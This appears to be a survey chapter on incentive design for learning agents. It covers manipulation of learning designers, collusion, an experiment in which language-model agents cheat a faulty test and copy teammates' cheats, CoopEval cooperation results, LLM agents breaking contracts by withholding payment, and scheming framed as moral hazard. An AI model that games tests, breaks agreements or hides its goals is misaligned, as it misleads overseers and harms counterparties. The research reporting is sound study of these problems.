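A little manipulation can help a leader that learns badly. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, the leader uses only the latest observation, and its estimate averages 0.462 when the true type is 1. A follower with a very small budget raises this average to 0.476, which reduces the leader's regret by about 0.3 per cent. With a budget about 33 times larger, the follower increases the leader's regret by about 6 per cent.

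### Keeping reports honest while learning

A designer that asks agents for information has to motivate them to be honest before it knows how much it must pay them. In Han and colleagues' image-labelling problem, the planner pays two people according to whether their labels agree. Suppose half the images show cats and half show tigers, each person is right 90 per cent of the time, and looking at an image costs each person 0.1. The cheapest workable rule pays each person 5/32 when they agree and fines each 5/32 when they don't. An honest labeller then earns 0.1 on average, which just covers the cost of looking.

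If the labellers are right only 80 per cent of the time, they agree less often and their average pay falls to 0.056, so they have no reason to look. A payment and a fine of 1 each would keep them honest at any shared accuracy from about 66 to 100 per cent. But at 90 per cent accuracy, the planner would pay each person 0.64 per image instead of 0.1, an extra 0.54 to protect against having misjudged the labellers' skill.

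To reduce this insurance safely as it learns, the planner first checks labels against correct answers from another source. It then relies on agreement between labellers and updates its payments at intervals that double in length. Honesty remains the labellers' best choice throughout with high probability, though those who consider their future pay might see a reason to appear less skilled than they are.

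### Shifting income between tax years

Agents can also profit from an incentive scheme without misleading the designer about what they want. For example, a worker who pays an annual income tax may be able to choose when to earn. The table shows the total tax on 200 coins earned over two years.

| | 40% on the first 100 coins each year, 10% above that | 10% on the first 100 coins each year, 40% above that |
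|---|---|---|
| 100 coins in each year | 80 | 20 |
| 200 coins in one year, none in the other | 50 | 50 |

If the tax rate falls as income rises, workers pay less tax by earning all their income in one year. If the rate rises with income, they pay less by earning the same amount each year. These workers are only exploiting a rule that everyone can see, so their strategy works even if the designer doesn't learn. Holding out for a larger bonus, by contrast, only works on a designer that learns.

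High earners in the AI Economist's simulated economy learned by trial and error to alternate between years of high and low income. In the original experiment, Zheng and colleagues found this behavior under both the learned tax schedule and the Saez formula, which taxed some higher incomes at lower rates. In the 2021 version, they did not see it under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

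The federal schedule gave workers no reason to alternate between high and low incomes but still produced lower welfare than the learned schedule, so a tax that is hard to game isn't necessarily a good one. The comparisons include the effects of gaming but don't isolate them, so the size of the welfare loss from gaming is unknown. Taxing workers on their average income over several years would remove the advantage of alternating.

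### Causing harm in order to be paid to stop

A contract in the game Cleanup can pay an agent for each piece of waste it clears. Agents in Cleanup can't add waste to the river, but in other settings an agent paid to clear waste may also be able to produce it. If the contract pays 1 per unit cleared, and producing and clearing a unit costs 0.5 in total, the agent makes a profit of 0.5 on each unit it produces and clears.

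Something similar happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. International carbon markets let plants earn tradable credits by destroying the gas, and a plant could get thousands of credits for each tonne (Scientific American, *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, studied plants in the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations credit scheme for projects in developing countries. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it, and the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they made.

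*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Kollmuss and Schneider, 2015) examined a similar scheme in Russia. At two plants, waste gas rose sharply between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Neither study was a controlled experiment, but chance doesn't easily explain why plants produced less waste just when it stopped earning credits.

Schneider proposes calculating credits from a strict benchmark for how much HFC-23 a plant should produce. A plant would then earn nothing extra by producing more, but the benchmark might also underpay a plant with a legitimate reason to exceed it.

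An owner can also demand payment for not destroying something. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2011) considers a rainforest whose owner might cut it down and a buyer who values it more if it stays standing. Both would gain from a sale at many possible prices. But if the buyer were certain to pay eventually, the owner would leave the forest standing while waiting for the money, and the buyer would then have no reason to pay yet. The buyer pays only if there is a danger of losing the forest, so in equilibrium the owner cuts it down at a positive rate.

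### Colluding against the payer

Han and colleagues' labelling rule makes honesty each person's best choice if the other is honest. But two labellers could agree to call every image a cat without looking at any. Their labels would always match, so each would collect 5/32, about 0.16, without doing any work, while an honest labeller only breaks even.

Han and colleagues suggest comparing each labeller with another labeller chosen at random. With ten labellers, two colluders would be compared with each other only one time in nine. They would gain nothing on average from comparisons with honest labellers, who see as many tigers as cats, so their average pay would fall to about 0.017. That is still more than an honest labeller's pay minus the cost of looking, so the planner would also need to raise the reward for honest labelling.

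Side payments make collusion easier. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 8, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If both bid their true values, the winner pays 8 and gains 2. If the winner pays the other bidder 1 to bid nothing, the winner gains 9, the other bidder gains 1, and the auctioneer gets nothing. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, 2024) found that self-interested players benefit from letting their learning programs make such payments. In a broad class of games, the payments raise the welfare of all the players. But in auctions they lead to heavy collusion, and the auctioneer's revenue is low or close to zero. A designer may therefore lose control of the incentives it sets if the agents can pay one another outside its scheme.

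### How cheating spreads

An agent that finds a flaw in how a designer measures success can earn a reward without doing the work. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether other agents copy this behavior. The agents received programming problems in which one automated test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

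When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The difference came mainly from that sentence. When Vaid added it to the instructions of agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid left it out of the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

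Cheating then spread through the record of teammates' work. The figures below come from several experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
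| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw those cheats then cheated themselves. Rejecting a cheat removes the impression that cheating is allowed, but the record still contains a solution that passes the test. This public record of offences helped agents break a rule, unlike the public records of punishment that helped Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn a common rule.

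Seeing an accepted cheat also made agents more likely to cheat later. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of these agents cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then planted one agent that kept cheating in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of it was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating reached only 12 per cent. All the agents followed the rules on the second problem, so cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next.

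Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The results suggest that a designer that pays for measured results can greatly underestimate how often agents will cheat as a group if it tests them one at a time.

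### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against an agent that holds out is to fix the bonus in advance. If the designer in the ten-round example commits to paying 1.1 throughout, refusing can't raise the offer, so the agent accepts at once. But the designer was adjusting the bonus because it didn't know the agent's cost. If the cost is 1.4, a fixed bonus of 1.1 gets no work.

The designer has to commit to the payments themselves, not just to how it will revise them. In Güçlü and colleagues' game, the leader announces its learning rule before play begins, and the follower uses this knowledge to manipulate the leader. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), the planner also commits publicly to an incentive rule, but it infers the agents' preferences from their responses and adapts. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) similarly combines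 learning agents' preferences with steering their behaviour. Under either approach, an agent that expects its response to affect later payments may still have a reason to hold out for higher ones.

Designers can keep learning but react more slowly. Suppose the designer in the example reviews the bonus only once, after five rounds, and raises it by 0.5 if the agent has refused at least once. An agent with a cost of 1 can now gain at most 2.5 by refusing, down from 12.5. But an agent whose cost really is 1.4 will refuse for five rounds instead of one, so the designer loses four more rounds of work.

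Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, worked out how long a delay has to be. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent values each round's payoff at γ times the value of the one before. If the designer can't react to an action for D rounds, misleading it brings the agent at most 1 extra in every round from then on. Today, those gains are worth no more than

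γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

The most an agent will give up now to influence the designer depends on the designer's delay and the agent's discount factor γ. To keep that amount below 0.05, the designer needs a delay of 6 rounds if γ is 0.5, 51 rounds if it is 0.9, and 757 rounds if it is 0.99. No delay is long enough if the agent values the distant future as much as the present.

Even with a delay, the designer has to allow for small distortions in the agent's behaviour. One general method runs D copies of a learning program in turn, which can multiply the designer's total regret by D. In some games, including setting a price for buyers whose demand is unknown, Haghtalab and colleagues reduced this increase to an extra loss that doesn't grow with the length of the game. They imagine a third party that enforces the delay by withholding information about the agent's actions from the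 designer.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses delays in a harder setting, where the designer sees only its own rewards and what the agent reports about itself. The paper proves that the designer's regret still grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This result also requires the agent to value later rewards less than present ones.

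When payments depend on many agents, each agent has less influence over them. Suppose the ten-round example has 100 agents and the designer raises everyone's bonus by 0.5 times the share that refused. An agent that holds out alone can gain at most 0.125, but all 100 could gain 12.5 each by refusing together. Haghtalab and colleagues note that other designers have used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's behaviour hardly changes the result. But noise makes the payments less accurate, and Araldo and colleagues argue that people would not accept a government that handed out incentives at random.

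Training a planner against agents that adapt to it can prepare it for tactics its designers didn't foresee. The AI Economist's workers learned to shift their income while the planner was still learning, so the planner could take this into account. The 2021 version needed a billion training samples for an economy of four workers. Each worker tried to maximise only its own utility within an episode of ten tax years, so none had a reason to give up utility in one episode to change what the planner learned for the next. The training therefore did not prepare the planner for agents that would do this.

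## Contracts and mediators tested on language-model agents

Researchers usually build a reinforcement learning agent for one kind of incentive scheme, so they can't easily compare how the same agent does under several. Language models make this comparison easier because they can read the rules of a new scheme and play immediately. *CoopEval* tested the same six models in four social dilemmas, with and without several remedies, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

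### The games and the remedies

| Game | All defect | All cooperate | Best payoff from defecting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 2 each | 3 |
| Public goods, three players | 1 each | 1.5 each | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 each | 5 each | 6 |
| Trust game | 4 each | 10 each | 20 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma uses the payoffs from earlier sections with 3 added to each. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets that price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another 4 points into a partner's business, which quadruples the money. The partner decides, without knowing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally.

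The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They gave it the full payoffs but not the name of the game, and labelled the actions neutrally. Without a remedy, the five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

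The researchers then tried four remedies:

- repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds;
- reputation: players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record, and in a fuller version also how that partner's earlier partners had behaved;
- mediation: a player can delegate its move to a mediator, which follows a published rule based on how many players have delegated;
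- contracts: a contract attaches a payment to each action, to or from the other players, and takes effect only if everyone signs.

For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and then voted for all the drafts it approved of. The draft with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. The players then decided whether to accept it, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

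A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. Players don't transfer points to each other, so a mediator can help those who have nothing to transfer, but they must let it act for them.

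### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

*CoopEval* proves that all four remedies can support any outcome that is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller record. In the proof, players follow the cooperative plan as long as everyone else does, and otherwise return to the original equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 point immediately but expects to lose 1 point in each of four further rounds. When players see only the last three rounds, as in the experiments, the researchers prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, so it may rest on empty threats.

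Defection by every player remains an equilibrium under every remedy. In the table above, a player whose opponent defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. Signing a contract likewise gains nothing if the other player refuses to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues could rule out such outcomes for contracts because one player proposed the contract and the others responded in turn. Here, every player drafts a contract and none knows who else will sign, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the models will cooperate.

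### How much each remedy helped

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
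| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and one holdout is enough to stop a mediator that cooperates only when all three players delegate. The models were more willing to sign contracts, and after signing they usually had an obvious best action. Repetition did best in the trust game. Each combination of models played only three times, so the overall averages are much more reliable than the result for any one combination.

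Reputation did badly because players didn't reward a good record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record at all. Showing a longer history tended to make the results worse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives outright, whereas a player has to interpret a record before acting on it. Tewolde also cautions that the study compared particular designs, and that reputation might work better if the players had a shared norm for judging past conduct. However, reputation did better than contracts in a version of the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Players averaged 4.96 points out of 5 when they saw their partner's record, compared with 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 with no remedy.

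### Selection among the models

Users might abandon models that earn little, so the researchers simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. All six models started with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more than average against the current population gained share and the others lost it.

Without a remedy, GPT-4o died out because it was the only model that often cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With remedies, models that defected or misused the remedy earned less than those that cooperated with one another, so selection raised the average to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored only 0.25 against the final population, while Gemini without reasoning scored 1. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation,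 where partners keep changing.

The near-perfect scores therefore describe the models that survived. None of the models changed its behaviour during the simulation, and nobody added a new model built to exploit the others. The result for repetition is still encouraging, because repeated play doesn't require anyone to enforce payments or act for the players.

Contracts also moved points from some models to others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed, although this figure varied widely between repeats. A player that foresaw the consequences would not have accepted this loss. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, but this problem mostly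 disappeared once selection had reduced the share of models that took advantage of Claude.

### What the models drafted and why they cooperated

The researchers checked whether each draft contract made cooperation at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of drafts passed, compared with 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen's drafts for the Prisoner's Dilemma usually made cooperation only a Nash equilibrium, as did Claude's for the Traveler's Dilemma. In the trust game, Claude succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the other models between 50 and 67 per cent.

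The trust game may have been harder because it needs much larger payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract only has to pay 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 by keeping everything, so a payment that would be generous in the other games is too small.

Most mediator drafts were also sound. Delegating to the mediator was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of drafts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, but the rate was about 22 per cent lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's drafts often failed in both of the latter games, Qwen's often failed in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game. Bad drafts did limited damage because a group needed only one good draft. In most games, at least one draft won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

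To find out why the models acted as they did, the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. The most common reasons for cooperating under a remedy were the model's own payoff and what other rational players would do. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, and reciprocity hardly appeared. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was best and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". A model's written reasons may not be what drives its choice, but here they fit its behaviour, since nearly all the models defected when defecting gave them a higher payoff.

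### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all six, and only part of the study has been repeated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a remedy, every model except GPT-4o again defected essentially every time.

They told each player how similar the other player was to it, but did not repeat the tests of contracts or mediators. If two players are likely to make the same choice, one might cooperate because it can then expect the other to cooperate too. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at some point between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent.

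When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to questions about morality or personality, the players achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain. The paper ranks this just above mediation, but mediation's 70 per cent is an average over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, mediation achieved 83 per cent and repetition 77 per cent. The similarity signal is also easy to fake, since only DeepSeek and Gemma, of five models tested, treated scores described as based on coin tosses or dice rolls as mostly meaningless.

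### Commitments that change the game

In *CoopEval*, players choose from a small table of payoffs that stays the same until they agree to change it. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven recent models in games where each decision changes what the next player faces. In one, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank can repay everyone with interest if they stay, but if many withdraw, it has to sell assets at a discount, which gives the others more reason to withdraw. In another, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and in a third, fifteen backers decide whether to fund a project that needs fourteen of them.

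When commitments were impossible, 77 per cent of the banks and 83 per cent of the borrowers failed. Fu and colleagues then tried three kinds of voluntary commitment, all enforced by the program. The table gives welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0) to the best (1).

| | Bank | Loans | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Bank, borrower or founder pays for commitments | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
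| Bank, borrower or founder asks for unpaid commitments | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Participants form their own coalition | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Paid commitments helped least on average in all three games. A bank that promises to pay depositors for staying adds to its debts and moves closer to insolvency, so the banks made few offers. CoopEval's contracts don't have this side effect, because their payments only move points between players.

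This doesn't show that payments are useless in general. Depositors want to stay if they expect enough others to stay, so they mainly need reassurance, like players in the Stag Hunt. Under Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, securing an outcome that is already an equilibrium costs nothing. The three kinds of commitment also differed in how easily players could leave and what they could see, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. In the crowdfunding game, however, Claude's projects launched in all five runs when the founder paid for commitments and in none otherwise.

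Results varied greatly between models. Claude's banks failed in all five runs without commitments and survived in all five with coalitions. With coalitions, the two GPT models together saved only one of their ten banks. Each model played only against copies of itself, so the results don't show how groups of different models would do.

### Contracts in ordinary language

A CoopEval contract is a short list of numbers that a program can apply without interpretation. Wyse and colleagues compared contracts written as code with contracts in ordinary language. In their board game, two players each use up a coloured chip for every square they cross, and each starts with chips of mostly one colour. On some boards, neither player can reach the goal without two chips from the other. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they may break these promises unless a contract makes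 them binding.

The researchers turned some agreements into a list of squares, which the game then applied automatically. For others, they kept the whole negotiation as the contract and had another model read it each turn and decide which moves it covered. On boards where the players needed each other, the share of games in which both finished was:

- 79 per cent with contracts in code;
- 61 per cent with no contract;
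- 46 per cent with contracts in ordinary language.

Ordinary-language and code contracts covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 of the four that players needed in each game. Players still had to trade for the rest, but they proposed fewer than half as many trades under ordinary-language contracts as under code. They also cited the contract in 94 per cent of their refusals, compared with 74 per cent under code. Players seem to have treated the vague ordinary-language contracts as more complete than they were.

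On boards where one player could finish alone, contracts written in code raised the dependent player's reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A selfish stronger player would have asked for something in return. The models were older and mostly small, and five of the six played each board only once under each kind of contract.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested stronger models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) in a setting that also has hidden information and no automatic enforcement. A customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language and then carry out the deal over eleven weeks. Only the customer knows its budget and how much it values each dish, and only the caterer knows its costs and the risk of spoilage. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side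 worse off than it would have been with no deal.

Most of the bad contracts came from settings where prices and deliveries were highly unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple bargaining program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better, even though it also kept its information private. The models rarely added clauses covering short deliveries unless the researchers prompted them to.

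The models also broke contracts with partners that kept theirs. Gemini did so least often, in 16 per cent of its games as caterer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 per cent of its games as customer, typically by withholding the last payment once the food had arrived. This raised its average payoff to 366, compared with 344 for a customer that kept to the contract. Breaking the contract was often more profitable in these games, so the results are consistent with the models' success in CoopEval, where a signed contract made cooperation the most profitable choice and no player could refuse to pay.

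Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 3 and 13 per cent of games. With both instructions, the models' payoffs as customers fell to roughly a compliant customer's, and as caterers they earned substantially less than a compliant caterer. An owner who cares only about profit would therefore have a reason to omit them.

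## Who sets and enforces the incentives

If an agent's owner can profit by not instructing it to keep contracts, someone else has to enforce them. Rules, payments and enforcement form an incentive layer on top of the game, and most of the schemes described so far assume that its operator is neutral. In Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts, for example, a program collects every fine and keeps none of the money. A company that ran the same layer for profit would choose different rules, even if it never lied or broke a promise.

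### A broker that works for itself

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out which rules a profit-seeking broker would choose. Suppose A and B can agree on cleaning the river only through a broker, which may charge B more than it pays A and keep the difference. As before, A's cost c and B's value v are private, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Either player can refuse to take part.

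A deal between an A with cost c and a B with value v creates a gain of v − c. But allowing it also makes other deals less profitable for the broker. A B with a higher value could now pretend that its value was v, so the broker has to leave such a B a little more to keep it honest. The chance that B's value is above v is 1 − v. Likewise, an A with a lower cost could pretend that its cost was c, and the chance that A's cost is below c is c. Subtracting both amounts gives what the deal adds to the broker's expected profit:

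(v − c) − (1 − v) − c = 2(v − c) − 1

This is positive only if v exceeds c by more than 1/2, so the broker blocks every deal worth less than that. It can do so by charging B a price of c + 1/2 and paying A a price of v − 1/2. Neither player can then improve its own price by lying. If c is 0.1 and v is 0.8, B pays 0.6, A receives 0.3 and the broker keeps 0.3. If c is 0.2 and v is 0.6, B would have to pay 0.7, which is more than v, so there is no deal, although cleaning would have created a gain of 0.4.

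To find the total gain, let x be the difference v − c. Small positive differences are more likely than large ones, and the density of x between 0 and 1 is 1 − x. If a rule allows a deal only when x is at least d, the expected gain is the integral of x(1 − x) from d to 1, which is

1/6 − d²/2 + d³/3

When d is 0, this is 1/6, the maximum possible. When d is 1/2, it is 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/12, half as much.

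| Smallest gain that allows a deal | Chance of a deal | Total gain | A and B, each | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full efficiency) | 50% | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| 1/4 (best rule without a subsidy) | 28% | 9/64 | 9/128 | 0 |
| 1/2 (most profitable for the broker) | 12.5% | 1/12 | 1/48 | 1/24 |

The broker takes half of the reduced gain, and A and B each get less than a third of what they would get under the best rule without a subsidy. The broker has the same information and powers under both rules, but it would choose 1/4 if it worked for A and B.

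A proposer who knows everyone's payoffs also captures the surplus from a contract but has no reason to block a worthwhile deal. The broker blocks deals because it cannot tell which players would accept worse terms.

The broker can do this only because A and B have no other way to trade. If they could also trade directly at a fixed price of 1/2, each would gain 1/16 on average, three times as much as through the broker. Neither would prefer the broker, whatever their cost or value. The right to refuse therefore protects players very little when the only alternative is no deal.

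### Who could be in control

| | What it can observe | What it gains from control | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents themselves | Their own instructions and whatever other agents show them | Better terms in each deal | Other agents, by refusing deals, and their owners |
| The agents' owners | Their own agents' records | The profit their agents make | Courts and trading partners, if they can find the owner |
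| The developer of a multi-agent system | Most messages and actions, if it pays to monitor them | A product that works and sells | Customers, who may see only the final output |
| A marketplace or payment platform | Every transaction that passes through it | Fees, data and advertising | Regulators, and users who are able to leave |
| A state | What the law makes people disclose | Tax revenue, public safety and political support | Courts, voters and the press |
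| The people affected, by vote | How the results affect them | Rules that suit the majority | Courts that protect minorities |

Agents that set their own incentives need to be able to commit themselves. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that this ability also makes threats credible. Ransomware, for example, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. Automatic commitments are also hard to take back if they turn out to be mistaken. In 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted it.

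Agents also differ in bargaining power. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If agents wrote the rules among themselves, the rules would probably favour owners who could afford the best agents.

Owners can inspect their own agents, but they are poor enforcers of their own promises. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that if a commitment works only by changing an agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the owner can escape it by shutting the agent down.

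*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a developer who builds a whole team of agents faces much the same difficulties as an employer, even though the developer writes all their instructions. Each agent works from information that its supervisor has not seen, and its stated reasoning may differ from what led to its decision. A supervisor that tried to read everything would save little by delegating.

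Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, can involve two problems from economics. If a model misbehaves now and hides it, the problem is moral hazard. If it behaves well until people trust it with more power, the problem is adverse selection, in which one party hides what kind of party it is before the other commits to a deal. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to adapt the remedies that economists have studied for both problems, including audits, screening and reputations.

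Their paper makes an argument but does not test these remedies, and they acknowledge that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to enter a contract. A bonus also works only on an agent that values it. A developer that can train an agent to want a bonus may be able to train it to want the task done well instead, which an employer cannot do. The comparison therefore seems more useful for monitoring and screening than for pay.

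A platform sees more of the market than any trader does, and it may earn more by using that position against its users. Chan and colleagues worry that a platform could lock agents in by refusing to let them take their reputations elsewhere, just as a restaurant can't move its profile from Yelp to Google. They also worry that a business that depends on advertising might prefer communication protocols that make it hard for agents to block adverts from other agents.

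Certifiers can fail too. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. Benjamin Edelman found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

States have powers that platforms lack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or even outlaw trade with unregistered agents. But Hammond and colleagues note that developers, computers and users are spread across many legal systems, and that international oversight of AI has been slow to develop.

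Voting can give a say to people who never trade but are affected by the results. The players who voted on Koster and colleagues' redistribution rules could judge the rules from experience, without knowing how a planner had found them. In an online vote, however, one person might pose as thousands by creating fake accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that each participant is a distinct human, such as scanning irises or having verified participants vouch for others.

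### The case for bargaining on open infrastructure

Supporters of decentralised markets argue that no central planner could keep track of what everyone wants. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. If one assistant gives way, the other can pay it in a digital currency, which the assistant that gave way can spend on a request that matters more to its user. The assistants can settle this without telling a planner how much their users care about these things.

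Agents could also pass payments back along a chain. If one agent answers a user's question with help from three others, each could receive a share for its contribution. This would reward useful specialists and give every agent a reason to improve its work.

In an auction for shared resources such as computing power, richer users could outbid everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user the same amount of currency to bid with, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The outcome counts as fair if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. They admit that more capable agents might still bid more skilfully, and that the auction would leave out people who have no agent or don't want one.

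They also cite a traffic study by Geffner and colleagues that favours decentralised control. In its model, planners that directly controlled most vehicles could not both give every participant a reason to join and withstand competition. Welfare reached its maximum only under decentralised competition. The result is a counterexample to the idea that central control always does better, but it covers only one kind of problem.

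Such bargaining works only if agents from different companies can recognise one another, communicate and make binding promises. Chan and colleagues want shared systems for this, like the protocols the internet runs on. They compare training a safer agent to training a better driver, and shared infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. Tomašev and colleagues want the standards to be open, so that no company can build a "walled garden" that shuts out its competitors' agents. In the broker model, open standards would give A and B another way to trade.

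Even an open standard can be hard to replace. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which routes data can take, but the protocol can't verify what they report. In 2008, a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Providers have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because each gains little by switching until many others have switched. Whoever writes the first widely used standard for agents may therefore shape the market for a long time, even without owning the standard.

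### The case for a central authority

The case for a stronger public role starts from the same social dilemmas that contracts are supposed to solve. Hammond and colleagues argue that private companies will do too little about the risks of interacting agents, because many of those risks are collective action problems. A company has less reason to pay for monitoring and incident reports that mostly protect other people than to build a communication protocol that makes its own agents more useful. This resembles the second-order free-rider problem in peer punishment.

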